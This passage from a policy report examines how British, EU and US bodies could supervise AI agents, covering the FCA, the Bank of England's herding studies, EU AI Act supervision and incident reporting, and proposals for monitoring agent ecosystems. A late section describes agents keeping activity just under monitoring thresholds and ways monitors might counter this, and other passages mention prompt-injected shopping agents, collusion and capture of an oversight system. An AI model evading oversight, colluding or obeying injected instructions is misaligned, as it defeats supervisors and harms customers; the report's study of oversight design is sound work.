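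He also wants it to focus on emerging designs and more capable models. That would help the FCA prepare, but it could leave less time for models that companies already use, whose faults would reach customers first. The team would also depend partly on developers' cooperation, because the FCA can demand records from a bank, but the bank may not know how a developer changed the model. Members of the AI Consortium named limited transparency from outside providers as a recurring problem in managing AI risk.

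The FCA would not need to develop every skill itself. AISI has published its testing software, and Mills recommends that the FCA maintain a relationship with the institute, especially on capabilities that could affect fraud, financial crime and cyber security. The Bank has already worked with AISI on its count of agent tools. The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) notes that the Bank's July financial stability report cites AISI's tests of frontier models.

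Borrowed expertise is most useful for questions about a model's general abilities, and less useful for learning how one bank's agent behaves with that bank's instructions, customer records and permissions. It also would not remove the competition for staff. Consortium members reported strong demand for AI skills and said companies also need people who can govern and oversee AI systems. If AISI, the Bank and the FCA each recruited separate teams, they would compete for many of the same people.

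### The FCA's response

In a response published alongside the review, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed Mills's work on behalf of the board and said the recommendations built on what the FCA was already doing. He defended the FCA's reliance on the Consumer Duty, which requires companies to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable. His statement did not commit the board to any of the seven recommendations.

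The clearest follow-up has been on the fifth, which calls for a trusted framework for agents in finance. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA's planned framework would cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November, the FCA published guidance for companies that plan to develop or deploy agents, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

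These measures mainly concern what companies and their agents must do, though a common way of identifying agents would also help the FCA connect records from different companies. Mills's fourth and sixth recommendations concern the FCA's own abilities.

### The Bank of England's view of agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole financial system. In spring 2026, it asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, and Bank staff then began a detailed study of each use. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains why these uses matter.

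Payment systems have to produce clear, predictable and legally certain results, while an AI model may respond differently to the same instruction. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, someone has to establish whether the customer authorised the payment, who bears the loss and whether the bank can reverse it. A single mistake may be easy to correct, but if thousands of agents make the same one, banks may need a lot of cash to refund customers before they recover the original payments.

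The committee found that companies in financial markets used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. They rarely let it trade by itself, partly because they could not reliably predict or limit its behaviour in changing markets. The committee expected that to change if AI began to outperform older models in tests. It asked whether regulators had the visibility, indicators and means to intervene that they would need to contain the collective behaviour of such systems.

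The AI Consortium's working group on contagion similarly suggested that supervisors should ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each company can deploy them safely. Some consortium members favoured standard incident reports and voluntary reporting of AI outputs, but these were their own views, not the policy of the Bank or the FCA.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, went further in a speech in Portugal on 29 June, saying "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She added that companies could not realistically rely on a person to check every action. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports her concern that AI could amplify volatility when markets are under strain.

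In the speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden also argued that AI should transform how central banks do their own work. She said the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. At the faster rate, task length would increase 64-fold in the two years between the Bank's surveys, though it does not measure how widely companies use agents.

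By the end of November, the committee was more concerned about agents. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that showed how hard it was to control individual agents and the interactions between them. It also warned that shared technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system. According to Business Quarter, the committee still thought agents had a limited role in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as companies gave agents more authority.

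One of its concerns was that agents could move deposits and investments quickly even when each agent was working as intended. Mills reports that British savers hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts and that one in five adults is open to letting AI make decisions for them. If agents moved a fifth of that money after the same change in interest rates, £60 billion would change accounts. Most of it would probably stay within the banking system, but a bank that lost deposits quickly might have to borrow or sell assets to replace them. The £60 billion is only a rough guide, because people open to using an agent may never do so and may have little in savings.

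### Whether AI traders herd

The Bank is studying correlated trading through Project Logos, with Germany's central bank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents built on language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the agents' decisions with those of simpler software that follows fixed rules.

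The team will control what information and constraints the agents receive, and observe how they divide their money between investments over time. According to a separate outline, also called *Project Logos*, the project will look for causes of correlated behaviour, test whether stress amplifies it and explore ways to influence it. For example, Breeden has suggested studying whether agents' goals could take account of public policy. The BIS still listed the project as ongoing when it updated its description in June, and Business Quarter described it as under way in late November. The partners plan a report, but have so far described the design and no findings.

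Logos compares language models with rule-following software, so it will not directly show whether AI traders herd more than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee, made that comparison by giving language models a trading game that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Each trader received some private information and could see what earlier traders had done.

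In a simplified version of the game, an asset is equally likely to be worth £0 or £100, and each trader receives a separate hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders receive good hints and buy. Everyone can infer their hints from their purchases, so the price rises to about £84. The third trader receives a bad hint, which cancels one of the good ones and makes the asset worth £70 on average. That trader should sell. Buying at £84 merely because the others bought would be irrational herding.

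Hansen and Lee found that the AI traders generally made more rational decisions than the people had. The AI traders relied more on their private information and were less likely to follow the crowd. This suggests that AI could reduce bubbles that grow because investors imitate one another.

Following the crowd can be rational when the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, because those trades may contain information that the price does not yet reflect. Hansen and Lee could get the agents to herd in such cases by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. The agents also showed some human-like biases, so they were not perfectly rational.

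The study is good evidence about imitation, but weaker evidence about correlated behaviour among agents that share a model. Suppose 100 traders each receive an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. The chance that most of the hints are wrong is well below one in 10,000. If all 100 use the same model to read the same news, and it is right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. The effect on the market may look the same as imitation, even though no trader has copied another.

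This problem appeared in Ross and colleagues' simulated market when every agent read the same false commentary. Lopez-Lira (2025) also tested language models in a simulated stock market, with an order book and dividends. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* suggests that agents' prompts can produce correlated trading too. A supervisor would therefore need to know which instructions and news sources agents share, as well as which models they use.

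Simulations can help regulators decide what to monitor, but regulators cannot use them to estimate the current risk without information about real companies. The Bank of England could ask companies to run the trading agents they use through the same simulated crisis, then combine the results. This would use the Bank's experience with stress tests and AISI's experience with testing agents.

### The charge of "wait and see"

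Parliament's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under financial oversight by the end of 2026. The Bank disagreed in its reply, which MPs published in April (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

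Breeden's reply lists years of work. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA consulted on how their rules applied to AI, and in 2023 the Bank issued principles for managing the risks of models in banking. It later helped set up the AI Consortium and made AI one of the PRA's supervisory priorities for 2026. Breeden also described scenarios for the economic effects of AI, plans to include AI in cyber and operational tests, and the simulations of herding.

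This is strong evidence that the Bank was not ignoring the risk, but weaker evidence that it could contain a failure involving many agents, because most of the work was research, discussion and guidance. In her letter, Breeden defended rules that do not depend on the technology a company uses, but promised to keep them under review. Less than three months later, she said the frameworks had not been designed for autonomous agents.

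The Bank had reasons for caution. Companies were still using agents mainly for lower-risk work, and detailed rules could soon have become outdated or discouraged useful products. But building data systems and recruiting specialists can take years. The Bank could start on both well before it knew which new rules it needed, and this work was less likely than detailed rules to hold back companies that use agents safely.

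### General-purpose assistants

British financial regulation applies to particular activities, such as arranging investments or giving regulated financial advice. An assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may influence someone's decision without doing any of these. The FCA would then have no direct authority over the assistant, even if its answers led people to move a lot of money. Mills found that 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice, although few knew that they might have no formal way to seek compensation.

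The boundary becomes harder to draw as assistants do more. An assistant might explain how savings accounts work, then recommend one to a particular customer, and later open the account and transfer the money. According to Albu, the FCA is most concerned about agents that make transactions, arrange borrowing or take investment decisions quickly and on a large scale. In its November guidance, the FCA warned that some products may need authorisation when they launch, while others may come under regulation as they develop.

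Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose models within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The review would examine how people use them and whether the FCA should change its guidance or ask the government to move the regulatory boundary. Mills also suggested new powers for the FCA. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring specific activities under regulation without requiring the companies involved to become fully authorised.

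Without such changes, financial regulators could see only part of what general-purpose agents do. If an assistant told a million people to move their savings, banks would report the transfers, but the instructions would be in the developer's records. The FCA might detect the sudden movement of money but be unable to require the developer to explain or stop it.

### Critical third parties

The critical third parties regime gives regulators a separate way to oversee some of the technology companies that banks depend on. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee its services to the financial sector. The regulators published their final rules in November 2024, but they could not apply them to any supplier until the Treasury designated it.

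The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties by April 2026, when Breeden replied to the MPs. In July it named the first four, effective 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The designations covered Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and Oracle's British company (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). On 17 November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*), bringing the total to nine.

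Breeden confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Designating a cloud company may also help with some AI risks, because banks often run models on rented computers. But regulators who oversee the computers do not necessarily learn how a model behaves, and a bank can run one company's model on another company's cloud.

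The regime also focuses on failures and disruptions, such as a model going offline and leaving 200 banks unable to process payments. But a model could lead 200 funds to sell the same shares while working normally, and the provider might have suffered no disruption. The FCA and the Bank could question the funds they regulate, but might need new powers to require changes to the model. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen its powers over critical third parties, which currently cover only systemic issues.

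## The EU's division between model and product supervision

British financial regulators can question a bank about its agents, but they often have no power over the company that developed the underlying model. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both, with one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the products that companies build on them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most of the systems.

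The Act places most duties on "providers". A model's provider is its developer, while a system's provider is the company that builds it, or has it built, and offers it under its own name. A software company that builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model and sells it to employers is a system provider, and the employers are deployers. An employer that builds its own agent is both the system provider and the deployer.

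### Who supervises an agent

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It made the AI Office solely responsible for some systems as well as for models. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August.

| What needs supervision | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
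| An agent whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| An AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| An agent built on another company's model | National authority |
| The exceptions: AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions | National authority, even if one company made both the model and the system |

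The exceptions mostly leave specialist supervisors in charge of their own sectors. Elsewhere, the authority that can test a developer's model also supervises the agents the developer sells, which should help it trace faults between the model and the agents.

A single agent can still have two supervisors. If an Italian employer buys a recruitment agent from the developer of the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the developer and the Italian authority supervises the employer. If the Italian authority suspects the developer of breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, which has up to four months to say whether it will. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get information about the model inside it, the AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

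### Powers over developers

AISI needs developers' consent to test their models, but the AI Office can demand access. Under Article 91, the Commission may request a developer's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

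Developers that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. On 1 September, it sent more than 30 companies questions about safety, security and copyright, Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

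Access to a model does not let evaluators see what customers' agents are doing. The Commission could probably use Article 91 to request some usage records, but only to check compliance. This power suits a single inquiry better than daily data collection.

The Act also defines systemic risk narrowly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If thousands of agents running on less advanced models all sold the same shares, the resulting crash might not count as a systemic risk.

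A voluntary code of practice, which 24 developers have signed, comes closer to addressing interacting agents. It lists collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems among the sources of risk that developers should consider. It also mentions ways to make agent ecosystems safer, such as identifying agents and monitoring incidents, but does not require developers to adopt them.

### Monitoring and reporting after sale

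Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system is in use. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is probably the Act's most direct requirement to study an agent ecosystem, but each provider has to start from its own system's interactions and use whatever data its customers and other sources supply.

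The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies could adapt their plans to their own organisation. This will save companies some work but make their results harder to combine.

Providers must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and generally no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or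 a "widespread infringement". The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. Incidents involving online agents may often have no clear location. In such cases, draft guidance would use the deployer's business address, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, which include systems intended for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that only shops or books travel would usually not be covered. General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same agent might book a flight or rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk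 uses in all its materials.

### The skills the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each country to give its authorities enough money, equipment and staff. The authorities must have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" who between them understand AI, "data and data computing", cybersecurity and how to protect personal data. They must also know about fundamental rights, dangers to health and safety, and the standards and laws that apply. The list does not include economics or network analysis.

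Authorities can still hire economists and network analysts, because the list is only a minimum and countries must review their needs every year. "Data and data computing" could also cover some network analysis. Some governments have chosen authorities that probably employ economists already. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries apply the Act, France plans to have its competition and consumer directorate coordinate the work. The Dutch draft law gives roles to the central bank and the financial markets regulator.

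The list suits the job lawmakers had in mind, checking whether a product meets its requirements. An official inspecting one recruitment agent needs to understand AI, data protection and discrimination law. To find out why several employers' agents failed in the same month, the official would also need to know which tools and models the agents shared.

The list applies to national authorities. For the AI Office, the Omnibus calls more generally for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, within budget limits. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

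### Three employers and one faulty tool

Suppose the rules for high-risk systems already apply in full, and three employers use agents to screen job applications: a retailer and a hospital group in Italy, and a shipping company in Finland. Two of the agents run on developer X's model and one on developer Y's, but all three read CVs through the same MCP server. On day 0, a faulty update makes the server record parental leave as unexplained absence, and the agents begin to reject parents who took it. This would probably count as a serious incident because it breaches anti-discrimination law.

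| Employer | Who provides the agent | Employer notices | Provider must report by | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian retailer | Developer X, using its own model | Day 10 | Day 25 | AI Office |
| Italian hospital group | A software company, using X's model | Day 20 | Day 35 | Italian authority |
| Finnish shipping company | The shipping company itself, using Y's model | Day 40 | Day 55 | Finnish authority |

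On day 10, the retailer must immediately report the problem to developer X, and then to the market surveillance authority. The Italian authority would presumably hear from the retailer first, while X has until day 25 to report to the AI Office. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the country where X or its legal representative is based. If that is Ireland, the Irish authority will receive X's report even though the rejected applicants are in Italy.

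The hospital group raises the alarm itself on day 20, so the Italian authority is the first body that could notice a pattern. The Finnish authority may know nothing until day 55. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should have heard about all three by then.

The two-day limit for widespread infringements would probably not apply. Under the Act's definition, an infringement must either harm people in at least two countries other than the one where it took place or where the responsible company is based, or be one of a set of harms the same company causes in at least three countries at once. A failure that involves three employers but only two countries is unlikely to meet either test.

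Someone at the Commission would still have to connect the three cases. Article 73 does not require reports to identify models and tools in a common way, so one provider might blame "the CV reader" and another "the screening agent". Each provider has to investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not specifically require system providers to report what they find. If the software company traced the fault to the server, it could stop using the server without telling anyone else.

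The server's operator is best placed to see the whole problem because it handles requests from all three agents. But Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the makers of such tools are generally neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts between these toolmakers and the companies that use their tools. The authorities could order changes to the agents but would have much less control over the server.

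The Act would work better if developer X's model had caused the failure. The AI Office could compare the retailer's case with the hospital group's, demand documents from X and test the model. Expertise in model evaluation would then help explain a failure that incident reports had revealed.

The dates also depend on each employer noticing the problem. A small employer might see two or three odd rejections and attribute them to chance, in which case its provider would have nothing to report.

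### The charge that the Act looks too early

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product goes on sale. A report may be accurate when written but not cover what an agent does months later, with new tools and in a new setting. Providers have to update their risk assessments and documentation, but can usually do so through periodic reports. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have a continuing view of how agents behave. They argue that more detailed legislation would not be enough, because regulators would also need staff, money and technical infrastructure.

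They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information already collected under the Act, as a first step towards understanding how different companies' agents interact.

The Commission can reply that the Act does cover products after sale. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, so the Act already provides some of the pooling that Gardhouse and colleagues propose. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to preserve data, explain their systems and admit inspectors.

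Incident reporting works well for failures serious enough for a company to recognise, but much less well for harm spread thinly across many companies. None of the 50 lenders in the earlier example would have had reason to report a few extra complaints as a serious incident. Like the FDA's reports of side effects, incident reports cannot provide a failure rate, because they do not show how many agents were running without trouble.

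The EU's main gap therefore differs from AISI's. European authorities have strong legal powers over the providers of models and high-risk systems, though not over most tool makers. But they have little regular data on the number of agents, their failures and their connections, and the Act does not clearly make anyone responsible for watching those connections day to day. Economists and network analysts could learn more from the incident reports, but could not recover information the reports leave out.

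### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Since August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

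Articles 72 and 73 kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but they have little practical effect for now because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It also postponed the deployer's duty to alert the provider and the authorities. Lawmakers gave companies more time partly because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

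If the CV server failed in December 2026, the employers and the software company would probably not have to report it under the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. But developer X might reasonably conclude that its model had worked normally, and the AI Office might not learn of the failure.

Even after the new dates, the rules will generally exempt systems already on sale until their design changes significantly. Companies update agents often, so whether the rules cover an agent will often depend on which updates count as significant. The Commission is still working out the details of how the AI Office will handle cases against AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to the Commission's draft rules.

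Many EU countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for choosing their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 of the 27 members had not announced their choices a week beforehand. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had designated both authorities that the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to approve the bodies that certify products. Twelve had made some progress, including Germany and France. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission can begin legal proceedings against countries that have not designated a market surveillance authority.

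These counts are only a rough guide to whether a country could supervise agents. Spain was among the twelve because it had not settled who would approve the certifiers, but it has had a specialised AI supervisory agency since 2023. Ireland had designated both kinds of authority but divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, which may differ widely in their knowledge of AI. Countries must next report on their authorities' funding and staff by August 2027, four months before the first of the postponed rules apply.

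## Proposals for who should monitor agent ecosystems

Under the EU's AI Act, no authority is clearly responsible for monitoring how different companies' agents affect one another, and neither Britain nor the United States has given anyone that job. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but they do not recommend who should close them. Governments' main options are to enlarge an evaluation institute, rely on each sector's regulators, create a new body, or have an institute advise the supervisors.

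### Enlarging an evaluation institute

Evaluation institutes already employ people who understand how agents behave, and such people are scarce. The most ambitious plan for enlarging one of these institutes is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, two members of the US Congress. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it.

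These plans are mainly about models. IFP's budget includes $13.7 million for continuous monitoring, but most of this would pay for testing new models and following how other countries use AI. The part closest to monitoring an ecosystem is a centre that would collect reports of AI-enabled attacks from banks, utilities and similar companies.

In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to do more than pre-release testing. They suggest that it research how to identify agents, verify them and trace their actions, in partnership with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. A monitor would need such tools, though AISI could develop them without operating them. They think AISI should not fund other people's research or lead the government's own use of AI, because this could overstretch its technical staff.

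Continuous monitoring would add a lot of work. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes five or six people, allowing for leave and training. The institute would need about 16 people to keep an AI specialist, a market analyst and a network analyst always on duty. At IFP's estimate of roughly $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, they would cost $5.6 million a year, more than half of CAISI's regular annual funding. Having staff on call at night would be cheaper, but they would respond more slowly.

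Giving AISI enforcement powers could also damage its testing. Developers probably give it early, unfiltered access to their models in part because it cannot fine them. If it could, they might hand over only what the law required. But voluntary access is already unreliable, as the 17-day interruption at the White House's request showed, and a legal right to test models would be more secure. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the EU's AI Office struggled to get access to some frontier models before its powers took effect. This shows the weakness of relying on voluntary access, but it is too early to know how well the new powers will work.

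An institute inside government can also lose its independence. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The administration later renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report of plans to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

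Some people think this closeness could bring the centre more influence and money. But a monitor sometimes has to announce that a large company's agents are causing harm, and it would be much less useful if politicians could suppress the warning. Congress could partly protect CAISI by writing its duties into law. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's current duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Someone would have to decide whether opposing such regulation abroad was compatible with supervising the same companies at home.

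### Relying on sector regulators

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* starts from existing regulators. It concludes that their basic tools still suit AI agents, provided that the regulators extend their reach to AI suppliers and monitor systems in real time. Sector regulators have powers and records, and they know what counts as harm in their field.

Agents, however, cross the boundaries between sectors. For example, a malicious instruction on a shopping website could make customers' agents leak personal data, take out loans and post fake reviews. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would deal with the leaks, the FCA with the loans and the Competition and Markets Authority with the reviews. Each might see a small rise in complaints, but none would see the instruction that caused all three problems.

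These three regulators and Ofcom, the communications regulator, already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They could use it to compare complaints and agree which of them should lead an investigation. But the forum does not include the energy or medicines regulators, and it has no power of its own to demand records.

Sharing evidence could also discourage companies from collecting it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that if a bank's monitoring reveals bias, the bank may have broken several laws. A company that monitors little can more easily plead ignorance. Regulators could reduce this problem by promising lighter penalties to companies that promptly report their own faults. The ICO already takes self-reporting into account, so the forum's members would have an example to follow.

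The paper also expresses doubt that regulators have the expertise to find systemic risks in all this information. It suggests that only the major AI providers may have suitable staff, and that the law could require them to do the analysis. The claim about staff is overstated, since AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each provider would also be judging its own product and would see only its own customers. Another reason for caution is that Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped fund the research.

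### Creating a new body

A new body could monitor the whole ecosystem from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work on institutions for AI agents and says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

Tomašev and colleagues describe what such monitoring might involve. Agents would trade in a controlled market, each with a registered identity linked to a legal owner. Software would continuously track transactions, dependencies and the flow of information to detect critical points and signs of collusion. Several independent bodies, staffed by certified professionals, could investigate and intervene. The design is mainly for a future network of agents and relies on separating the market from the open internet. A new agency today would have to monitor agents that already use the open internet, without those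 controls on entry.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) compares the problem with financial regulation, which moved from checking whether each firm was solvent to protecting the stability of the whole system. The comparison supports creating a new mandate more clearly than creating a new organisation, because Britain gave responsibility for the whole system to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which can use the Bank's staff and data.

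A separate agency would start with neither, and recruitment can be slow. The EU AI Office launched in 2024 but still had no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser in the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI, which was new in 2023, hired more quickly and had about 250 staff by August 2025. However, it began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's initial funding, and had unusual freedom to hire.

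A new agency would probably need longer to obtain data than to hire staff. Companies may hesitate to give their trade secrets to a body with no record of protecting them, and the American stock market's audit trail took years to build even under a binding rule. The agency could start with public information and daily counts of agents and failures, then ask for more detailed records once companies had seen how it handled the earlier data.

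Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could take control of a central system for overseeing agents and disable it or use it for their own ends. Dividing authority among several overseers would reduce this risk, though it would make a quick response harder. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* suggests safeguards for a "verifier" that can block agents' actions while a system is running. The verifier's operators would have to publish its error limits, log its decisions and let people contest them. A public agency with the power to block agents' actions would need similar rules.

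### Having the institute advise supervisors

Britain has already begun to divide the work through AISI's project with the Bank of England. Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, and notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

If AISI's tests showed that a model or tool shared by several banks was at fault, the FCA could tell the banks to stop using it until someone fixed the problem. AISI would contribute its knowledge of models without having to punish anyone.

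Developers might still worry that AISI would pass on what they had told it in confidence. The government would need clear rules about what the institute could share, with an exception for serious danger. Too broad an exception would make developers less willing to share information, but a supervisor could be left unaware of a known fault if the exception were too narrow.

Decision-makers may also ignore an adviser. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government forced the company to withdraw it, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision. The FDA's drug safety office had a similar problem when it could only advise the office that approved drugs. Parliament could require supervisors to answer the institute's advice in writing within a fixed time, and normally to publish both the advice and the answer. Supervisors could still make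 the wrong decision, but they could not leave recommendations unanswered.

Dividing the work is probably the option Britain could start soonest, because the institute and the supervisors already exist. But it would leave the existing gaps between their responsibilities. If agents on a site like Moltbook began spreading a harmful instruction, AISI might be able to explain it but have no obvious supervisor to advise. The government would have to name a lead supervisor for such cases and let it combine records from the others. Gardhouse and colleagues have suggested that the AI Office pool records in a similar way.

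### Agents that stay just under the limit

Whoever monitors agents will have to decide what triggers an alert, and agents may learn to avoid those triggers. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below fixed thresholds, for example by slowing a burst of transactions to avoid an automatic pause. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. An agent could learn this behaviour simply because pauses made it less successful at its task.

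Suppose a marketplace investigates any agent that makes more than 100 purchases a minute. An agent can make 99 a minute indefinitely without being investigated, and ten agents with the same owner can make 990 between them. The marketplace can detect the group by adding up each owner's purchases, if it knows who the owners are.

To catch the single agent, the monitor could vary its measures and keep them secret, as Tomašev and colleagues advise. If it picked a new limit at random each day between 50 and 150 purchases a minute, an agent making 99 purchases a minute would have about a 49% chance of exceeding the limit on any given day, and over a 99% chance of exceeding it at least once in ten days.

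But an honest agent that made 80 purchases a minute would exceed the secret limit on about three days in ten, and its owner could not know how to avoid this. It seems fairer to publish the limits that trigger pauses or penalties and keep secret those that trigger only a closer look.

Evaluation institutes could help design both kinds of limit. AISI already searches its own tests for cheating, so its staff could try to evade a supervisor's alerts before real agents do. The supervisor would still have to decide which activity was harmful and how many false alarms companies should tolerate.

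### How many specialists each body has

| Body | Date | Total staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 |
| AISI | 2025–26 annual report | No total | More than 100 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's | No figure |
| EU AI Office | 2026, before August | More than 140 | Most of the more than 40 people in its AI safety unit; no figure for other units |

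AISI's 2025 figures come from Transformer, and its later figure comes from the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The AI Office's numbers come from a European Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. CAISI's headcount is missing, but if AISI still had about 250 staff in July 2026, CAISI would have had about 80 at most.

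Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts a government loan worth about $5 million a year to CAISI, on top of its regular $10 million. Both ratios imply that AISI has about $80 million to $90 million a year.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, slightly more than already worked in its evaluation unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That estimate is for supervising models, so monitoring agents from many companies would probably require more people.

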